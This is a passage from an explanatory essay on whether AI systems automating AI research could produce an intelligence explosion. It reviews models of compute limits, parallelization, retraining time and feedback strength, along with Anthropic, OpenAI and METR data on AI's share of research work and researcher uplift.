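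But the 2023 figure is a long extrapolation from very small models and depends heavily on how well LSTMs scale, which few people have studied. The analysis also ends in 2023 and covers only a model's initial training, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced today's reasoning models.

Cunningham and colleagues show what scale dependence could do to an intelligence explosion. The usual calculations assume that an AI system's capability *C* is algorithmic efficiency *A* multiplied by training compute *T*. As an extreme alternative, they consider

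*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. Algorithms then help only as long as there is enough compute to make use of them. The table compares the formulas, in arbitrary units.

| Efficiency *A* | Training compute *T* | *A* × *T* | min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
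| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |

The first tenfold improvement in algorithms raises capability tenfold under both formulas. Under the alternative formula, the next tenfold improvement adds nothing until the developer has more compute. Doubling the compute then quadruples capability, because the developer can also make better use of its existing algorithms. In that case, automated research on fixed chips would produce a burst of progress and then stall, and the explosion would have to wait for new data centres.

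But AI companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as university labs do now. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid self-improvement may still be possible this way. If they are right, the historical pattern reflects what companies were looking for and is weak evidence of what an automated workforce could find under different constraints.

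### Leftover tasks

If AI does 95% of a process instantly but people take as long as before to do the other 5%, the process becomes at most 20 times faster. The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists taste, creativity and bureaucracy among the things that may remain in that last 5%. It also argues that getting around such bottlenecks takes years of trial and adaptation, as it did when Indian drug makers developed much cheaper manufacturing processes.

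The limit is higher if more work on some tasks can partly make up for less on others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a large set of tasks, of which AI can do a growing share but never all, while people concentrate on the rest. With the degree of substitution between tasks that Tadepalli assumes (an elasticity of 0.61), unlimited AI labour on 95% of the tasks would raise research output about 2,200-fold, compared with 20-fold if no substitution were possible. Each time the human share halves, this ceiling rises about sixfold, so progress can keep accelerating even if AI never takes over the last task.

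To get near the ceiling, a developer also needs a lot of AI labour. If the stock of chips is fixed, automating more tasks only spreads the same compute more thinly, so the extra labour has to come from software that does more work per chip. An explosion therefore requires fast progress in both the share of tasks that AI can do and the efficiency with which it does them. Tadepalli estimates a return for each, and both returns, like *r*, must be above 1 for an explosion. The return for the share of tasks is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), based on how quickly AI systems have become able to complete longer tasks. The return for efficiency is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are very uncertain.

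When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of all draws. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out limits on experimental and training compute, so the 49% applies only if neither kind of compute is a bottleneck.

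*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an economy with several linked fields of research. Hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. They can delay it, and would stop it if the human share shrank too slowly. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

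### Too many researchers at once

Even a fully automated laboratory might not have enough useful work for millions of researchers to do at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. Adding more engineers, no matter how many, won't double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. The growth equation leaves out this limit.

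Trammell adds another ingredient, "parallelization technology", which is whatever helps researchers divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, and software that manages teams of AI agents is another. Useful research effort is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology that lets them all work at once.

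In Trammell's model, the usual calculation holds if parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the software the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to keep growth exponential, automation might raise the pace once without making it accelerate indefinitely. So an *r* above 1 doesn't guarantee an explosion in this model, though an *r* below 1 still rules one out if inputs are fixed.

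*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) gives a small example of this coordination problem. AI agents were trying to improve code that reads XML, a common file format. A coordinating agent proposed three different tasks, but the experimenters withheld its instructions from the workers. All three workers then wrote code for the same feature, and none improved the score. Later, two of them submitted code that was identical apart from one label. Workers that received instructions could build on earlier improvements. Three agents are far fewer than a million, but even at this scale extra workers didn't help without coordination.

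AI systems that do research have advantages over human researchers, though. Copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. AI systems can also become more intelligent instead of more numerous. Current copies tend to make the same mistakes, but developers may eventually be able to make them think in more varied ways than any human team.

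Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT faster, for a fixed period. The results would show at what size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much improving their coordination tools helps. Until someone runs this experiment, it's unclear whether the limit would cause a short delay or prevent sustained acceleration.

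### Fast progress on tasks that AI can check

A shortage of training data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by having a model attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that pass an automatic check. Much of AI research allows similar checks, since an agent can change some code, run it and see whether training got faster. Biology depends more on slow, expensive and noisy experiments.

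Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities to improve, so an acceleration might be narrow. Suppose that each 1% improvement in algorithms raises their growth rate by 0.3% but makes further improvements 0.5% less beneficial to broad capabilities. The algorithms then improve faster and faster while progress in broad capabilities slows.

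Chan and colleagues think society would have more time to respond if AI at first became superhuman in only a few areas, such as mathematics and cyber operations. But a lead in cyber operations alone could upset the balance of power, even if medicine and manufacturing changed little.

The acceleration might not stay confined to AI research either. An AI system that only tries to score higher on research benchmarks could discover a way to learn from far less data, or to keep learning while people use it. Either discovery would make scarce data less of a limit in every other field. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* grants that current systems are very good at exploiting known approaches where feedback is plentiful, but questions whether they will come up with genuinely new ones.

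### How a growth spurt ends

Research on AI algorithms is itself uneven, and AI will probably help more with some parts of it than with others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where checking a result is cheap, for example in making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones in the design of new architectures. They show how this could produce a temporary growth spurt. Suppose training requires two processes with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂, and AI can only improve the latter. The compute costs of the two processes add up, so the overall efficiency *A* follows from

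1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Suppose training consists of two processes that each use one unit of compute at the start, and AI improves only the second. When AI doubles that process's efficiency, *A*₂, training takes 1.5 units instead of two, so overall efficiency rises by 33%. The next three doublings of *A*₂ raise overall efficiency by 20%, 11% and 6%. Even if the second process needed no compute, training would still take one unit, so overall efficiency would only have doubled.

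The spurt can last much longer if AI can improve almost everything. If the part it can't improve uses only 1% of the compute, efficiency can rise up to a hundredfold. That is still less than the 512-fold improvement on the 17-month curve, which would require AI to improve parts that account for more than 99.8% of the compute. Some parts also have limited room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

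Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to transformers alone provided 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. New architectures take a lot of compute to test. If they continue to provide the largest gains, AI could quickly use up the improvements that take little compute to test and then depend on a much slower search.

There are early signs of such a pattern. Cunningham and colleagues report results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on agents that try to speed up the training of NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, and a better model's progress might level off much later.

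A spurt would end for good only if AI never learned to improve the remaining part. Otherwise, another spurt could follow, and progress over several years might come in bursts with slower periods between them.

### Why chips and money take years

More chips would relax several of these limits, and AI can help provide them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the software loop from a chip technology loop, in which AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. One round of the chip loop can take years, because a factory has to make each better design, and the finished chips need a data centre and power.

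Money creates another feedback loop. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which the developer spends on more compute and data to build better AI. This is already happening at individual companies. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress accelerates if the combined strength of the software and economic loops exceeds 1. A software loop of 0.6, near the top of the range that Ho and Whitfill calculated for a fixed stock of chips, would fade on its own. If the economic loops added 0.5, progress would accelerate, but its pace would depend largely on how fast investment and construction could proceed.

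Investors also have to commit money before anyone knows how quickly demand will grow. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying he can't buy $1 trillion of compute a year in 2027 because the company would go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late. Local opposition can cause further delays. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. In the longer run, spending on AI can't keep growing much faster than the economy that pays for it.

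Even if chips limited developers, they could continue to make rapid progress for as long as the total stock of AI computing power kept growing at its current rate, which an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts at about 3.3-fold a year. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automated software research and just 5% automation in other fields lead within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite.

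## How long one round of improvement takes

Growth can become infinite in these models because each improvement speeds up research the moment someone finds it. In reality, if an AI researcher discovers a better training method, the AI researchers already at work get no smarter until the company has trained, tested and deployed a new model. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one such round the generation time, and shows that growth can't become infinite unless this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

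### How an equation reaches infinity

Suppose that the speed of progress depends only on the current level of AI capability, *A*:

d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*)

A small step d*A* then takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), and the whole climb takes the sum of all the steps:

time to infinity = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from the starting level to infinity

If *f*(*A*) = *A*² and *A* starts at 1, this integral is 1, so *A* becomes infinite after one unit of time. If *f*(*A*) = *A*, the integral is infinite. Growth is then exponential, and *A* eventually passes every level but is finite at every date. In the growth equation for fully automated research, *f*(*A*) is proportional to *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*), so *A* becomes infinite in finite time whenever *λ* is larger than *β*. (Ord writes *r* for this exponent. It is a different number from the ratio *λ*/*β*, but both are above 1 in the same cases.)

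A narrow range lies between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite. If *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but the integral is still infinite, so growth never becomes infinite. This could happen if each researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, for example because they learn a little from each other. Ord considers this case fragile because any extra difficulty in finding ideas could push growth out of the range. When improvement comes in rounds, however, growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite is the normal case.

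### Ord's theorem

If *A*ₙ is the level of capability after *n* rounds, the equation becomes

*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ)

If *f*(*A*) = *A*² again and each round takes three months, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after 15 months, 3,263,442. Under the continuous equation, it reaches infinity within the first three months. With rounds, capability is finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds fit before that date and each adds a finite amount.

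Ord compares AI self-improvement to a microphone that picks up its own sound from a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. People often don't hear such short steps, so a continuous equation describes the rise well enough. But the steps in AI development can last months or years.

Now let the rounds vary in length. Let *T*ₙ be the length of round *n* and Δ*A*ₙ its gain. Ord's theorem is:

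*A* becomes infinite in finite time if and only if Σ*T*ₙ is finite and Σ Δ*A*ₙ is infinite.

The proof has three cases. If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. If the gains add up to a finite total, *A* can't rise by more than that total, even after infinitely many rounds. If the lengths have a finite total and the gains don't, all the rounds finish by a certain date, and *A* passes every finite level by then.

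Ord's example of shrinking rounds goes back to Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Suppose AI systems do all the work of making chips faster. Each time chip speed doubles, the systems think twice as fast and need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next ones take one year, half a year and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The table compares this with a developer whose every round takes three months and doubles capability.

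| Time elapsed | Doublings with three-month rounds | Doublings with rounds of 2, 1, 0.5 … years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 | 1 |
| 3 years | 12 | 2 |
| 3.5 years | 14 | 3 |
| 3.75 years | 15 | 4 |
| 4 years | 16 | infinitely many |

The developer with fixed rounds is ahead for almost the whole period. The other catches up only about an hour before the end, when it would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in about an hour.

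The theorem determines whether a curve ends in infinity, but not how fast it rises. Two of Ord's examples show the difference. In one, round *n* takes 1/*n* of the first round's time, and each round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. Starting from 1, *A* goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits. If the first round takes a year, these four rounds take about two years. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total, so *A* never becomes infinite. In the other example, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 of the first round's time and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. If the first round again takes a year, *A* does become infinite, but only after about a century, so the first example would surely seem more like an explosion to anyone living through it.

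### From seconds to decades

The length of a round depends on what the AI system improves, and Ord's examples range from seconds to decades. An agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. Post-training, which teaches a pretrained model particular skills, usually takes less time than pretraining.

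Data centres take longer than pretraining but less time than chip-making machines. Epoch AI estimates that a very large one takes one to three years to build. Colossus, a 300-megawatt supercomputer, took only 122 days, but Meta's much larger Hyperion cluster will take four to five years.

The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly if everything else stays the same. Whether an intelligence explosion could take months rather than years depends largely on how much developers can shorten training and how much they can improve a model without training a new one from scratch.

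### Can training runs get shorter?

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A longer run lets a company put more computation into a model with the same chips. But the company is committed to the algorithms and hardware it starts with, so beyond a certain run length it would do better to wait and start with improved ones. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months and expected the trend to reach it around 2027.

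The limit itself depends on how fast the field moves. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips improve 1.35-fold for the same price. The longest worthwhile run, in years, is then one divided by the combined growth rate:

1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

If algorithms improved ten times as fast and chips no faster than now, the same formula would give a training run of about one month. A company would therefore have a strong reason to keep its runs short during an intelligence explosion, because a model that took nine months to train would be far out of date by the time it was finished.

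Much shorter runs are already possible for some models. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained the base model for its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, on roughly 8,000 chips. It reports that 90% of the time was productive and the other 51 hours were overhead, which implies that the whole run took about 510 hours, or three weeks. The finished model is competitive with others of similar size, though a larger one would need more chips or more time.

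Developers can also use better algorithms to shorten their training runs instead of training better models. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson roughly estimates that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, because the company uses one doubling to halve the length of its runs. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% longer than it would without retraining.

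That estimate assumes companies shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up. If full automation arrives while a run still takes about three months, the delay is much greater. Davidson also simulated this case, with software efficiency initially doubling every month or so, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months capability takes to become infinite in his model.

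| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

On the 17-month curve, the pace doubles about every 2.6 doublings, so the middle row is the closest match. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs get shorter beforehand or developers find large improvements that need no retraining. His simulated curves still reach infinity because the simulation treats retraining as a continuous process with no minimum length. Ord rejects this assumption, and a version of the simulation in which each AI model starts from scratch could be slower.

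### Improving the same model again and again

A company can avoid the wait for pretraining by improving a model it already has. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all the gains came from post-training. But the gains from one base model may shrink with each round.

In *CoEvoBench*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading AI models to improve a small language model and its scaffold on tasks that included repairing software and operating apps. Each of the five had 24 hours and four chips per attempt. Gains shrank quickly after the first new version, which typically accounted for about three-quarters of the total in successful attempts. That version was the largest single step in 25 of the 28 successful attempts the researchers reviewed.

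The work was difficult partly because the model and its scaffold depend on each other. In one attempt, training helped the small model solve five more test tasks. After a change to the scaffold, the same trained model solved four fewer tasks than the untrained one, and only retraining with the new scaffold restored the gain. A larger project might do better, since none of the five here used reinforcement learning, the method behind much recent progress. The small model also never took over the research on its own successor, so the experiment covers only half of the loop.

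*The Trinity* (2026) found that gains declined less from round to round in a system that improves an agent's modules while the underlying model stays fixed. The first round produced the largest gain, but rounds two to four together added 9.4 points out of 100 on the benchmarks the system practised on and 6.4 points on others.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the full loop. Its system, AIDE², rewrites the scaffold of an AI research agent and keeps a rewrite if the agent then does better on a set of research tasks. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites, about one every two hours, and kept seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's staff had developed over two years. AIDE² was still finding improvements at step 85, although Ord expects this kind of loop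 to run out of them.

However, the agent built by the staff proposed all of these rewrites, so the improved agent did not speed up its own improvement. Srikanth and colleagues ran an "ignition test" to see whether it could. They let an improved agent from the middle of the run propose the rewrites in three new runs, and used the staff's agent in three others. The average final scores were almost identical, at 0.780 and 0.782. Runs with the improved agent came close to their final scores after about 20 steps, and runs with the staff's agent after about 40. But the results varied so much between runs that Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive, and more runs would have been too expensive.

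### A fast exponential instead of infinity

Ord thinks every loop probably has a minimum length, because some part of the work will always take time. If each round then multiplies capability by the same factor, growth settles into an exponential. He describes a likely path with four phases:

- People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
- AI systems take over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
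- The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
- Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

For example, suppose each round doubles capability, the first takes four months, and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before. With no minimum length for a round, capability would become infinite after 16 months. If no round can take less than one month, the first five rounds take just over a year, and each later one takes a month. After 16 months capability has grown 256-fold, and it keeps doubling every month, four times as fast as at the start, until it gets close to the ceiling.

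Self-improvement could stop far below perfect intelligence. Besides the limits of chips, algorithms and data, Ord mentions that flaws in the AI system that started the process might end it early.

A quantity can also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes goes to infinity as its reliability reaches 100%. The system might then be perfect at a narrow set of tasks and still unable to learn as efficiently as a person.

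Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year. His argument removes infinite progress from the case for "months", but still allows a very large speed-up. Its size depends on how much the software improves in each round as well as how long each round takes. By the estimate behind the 17-month curve, software quality currently doubles in about 4.5 months. To go ten times as fast, a company would have to improve its software about a hundredfold per round if rounds took three months, or a little under fivefold if they took one month. Improvements that need no new training run would make this easier.

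In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2026, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. The theorem alone doesn't support that conclusion, since it allows growth that is explosive by any ordinary standard.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also includes the delay before an improvement feeds back, but asks whether improvements multiply from round to round. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics:

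*R* = *χa*/*σ*

Here *a* measures how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, and *χ* (chi) is the share of that effect left after losses in testing, integration and deployment. *σ* measures how quickly further progress gets harder (it had a different meaning in the earlier discussion of compute). If *R* is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round, and if *R* is below 1, the effect fades.

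The delay doesn't affect whether *R* is above 1, but it limits how fast improvements can multiply. If *τ* (tau) is the delay, the growth rate of an extra improvement can't exceed

ln *R*/*τ*

This amounts to an *R*-fold increase per round. If *R* is 2 and each round takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at best double every six months, no matter how many researchers or chips the company adds. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the round or raise *R*.

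Burtsev simulated the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning competence across many tasks, and from there to superintelligence. He kept the delay at half a year and varied only *a*.

| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With the strongest feedback, going from AGI to superintelligence takes about five months, which is less than the six-month delay, because the AI systems of six months earlier are already productive enough to do most of the research needed to reach superintelligence. The scenarios don't show how likely such a fast takeoff is, because nobody has measured *a*, and Burtsev chose its values to produce different outcomes. He also chose where AGI and superintelligence lie on his scale, and set the path without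 feedback to reach AGI in 2050, in line with expert surveys.

In these scenarios, *R* eventually falls below 1 as researchers exhaust current methods. With an *a* of 3, *R* rises only slightly above 1 and falls below it again well before AGI, but AGI still arrives 11 years earlier than it would without feedback. A new architecture could make progress easier again and start another period of acceleration.

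*R* can also be above 1 for a whole industry even when it is below 1 for every company in it. Suppose two companies each have an *R* of 0.7, and each benefits from the other's improvements with a strength of 0.4. Together they have an *R* of 1.1. In Burtsev's simulations, three developers who share improvements freely get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, although none has an *R* above 1 at the start. Three closed laboratories, which do more research but share little, take 6.1 years. If AI research works like this, the acceleration could depend on the same exchange of ideas that keeps any one developer from getting far ahead.

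## How much AI research AI systems now do

The closest substitutes for a measurement of Burtsev's feedback strength are AI companies' figures on how much of their research AI systems do and how much this speeds up their staff. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the evidence consists almost entirely of patchy information that companies release voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI have published much more since then, but they still choose what to measure and do most of the measuring themselves.

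### Lines of code

AI's share of the work is easiest to measure in code. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only merged lines that the company can trace to Claude, so it may be slightly too low. Some of the remaining lines come from automatic tools, not people.

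AI can write most of the code while increasing useful work only slightly. Suppose an engineer still writes the 100 lines a day that matter most, and an agent adds 900 lines of small tools that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. AI then writes 90% of the code, but the engineer's main work goes no faster. A 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this argument and includes a guess that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

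Code per engineer has the same weakness. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

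### Research tasks

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure research more directly by estimating how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, with people supervising only at a high level. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Chan and colleagues, reports that this share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and the company plans to have outside evaluators work inside it and check such figures.

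If every piece of work were equally valuable and people did as much as before, a 26% share for Claude would mean about 35% more research in total, since 100 divided by 74 is 1.35. The real effect could be smaller if Claude leads mostly routine projects, or larger because Claude also helps with much of the work that people lead.

OpenAI's figures cover running time, spending and success at particular tasks. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, reports that by mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. By mid-August, agents accounted for about three-quarters of the combined hours, but this doesn't mean that they did three-quarters of the research, because an hour that an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as any other.

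The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. OpenAI says a switch to more expensive models may explain part of the increase. Cunningham and colleagues also quote the company as saying that the share of research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, which may have been tiny. Still, chips running agents can't run experiments at the same time, so the company evidently thinks the agents' work is worth giving up some experiments.

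OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed in November with estimates of how often agents finish tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Kind of task | Earlier rate | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
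| Monitoring training runs for problems | not given | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | not given | 25% (August to mid-October) |

The success rates for both lengths of task at least doubled in seven months. But they cover only tasks researchers chose to give agents, and researchers presumably keep much of the work they expect agents to fail at. OpenAI adds that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise can't be attributed to better agents alone. It would understate the agents' improvement if researchers handed over harder tasks as they came to trust agents more, and overstate it if they learned which tasks suit agents.

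The September report used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded, and left out tasks with an unclear outcome. Over the preceding six months, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

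According to the September report, OpenAI researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team stopped holding its sessions for troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI found no sign that people were taking their questions to another human-run channel instead. These changes are minor, but they may be the report's most convincing sign that daily work has changed. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company had much more compute by then.

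There is less information about other companies. Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying that it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". Those degrees could range from an occasional suggestion to a finished project.

### From running experiments to choosing them

Claude's best results come from tasks where someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the answer. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. On average, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the code is to begin with, so Anthropic warns against treating the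 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training.

In another experiment, agents had more freedom as they worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as it would have if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

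To test judgement, Anthropic looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, showed different Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposed step was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

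The comparison favours the models because it includes only moments when a person chose badly. In another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win about 42% overall. Nobody has published how common each kind is. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone, because all the models were tested on the same moments, and it suggests that AI systems are improving at small research decisions. It is weak evidence of how well they can choose a problem to work on for the next year. OpenAI found that high-level planning still accounted for a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

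### How much faster people work

Uplift is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. The best way to measure it is to decide at random when people may use AI. METR did this in a trial published in 2025 with 16 experienced software developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%.

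Those developers used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Their mistaken estimates are more relevant, because most newer figures on uplift come from asking people. When METR later tried to repeat the experiment, many developers kept certain tasks out of the study because they no longer wanted to do them without AI. The results suggested a speed-up, but they probably missed some of the work where AI helps most.

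Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, reported getting 1.4 to 2 times as much done with AI. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. The respondents also work for the company that makes the model. Cunningham and colleagues call the sizes of such estimates "hard to interpret" but consider the upward trend clear.

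Even an accurate report about individual tasks can give the wrong impression of research as a whole. Suppose a project takes ten hours, five for coding and five for thinking, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes half an hour and the thinking still takes five, so the project takes 5.5 hours and goes about 1.8 times faster:

1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8

Even if coding took no time, the project would only go twice as fast. The table shows how the overall speedup depends on the share of the work that AI helps with.

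| Share of work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if that work goes 10 times faster | Total speed-up if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

People also change what they do when part of their work takes less time. Suppose the same researcher keeps spending five hours on coding and five on thinking. The coding would have taken 50 hours without AI, so the researcher now does in ten hours what would have taken 55, and could truthfully report an uplift of 5.5. But nobody thought the extra code was worth writing when it took that long. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on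 them. In its poll, Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking only about the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff gets as much done as the full team without them, the agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. That is well below Anthropic's fourfold estimate, though the question was hypothetical and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues.

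### From uplift to faster progress

Progress in AI also depends on compute, so it should speed up less than the researchers do. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's critical response, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, argues that if the fourfold uplift were real, ten times as much would mean every researcher working 40 times faster, which would far more than double the pace. The post's guess is that about five times would be enough.

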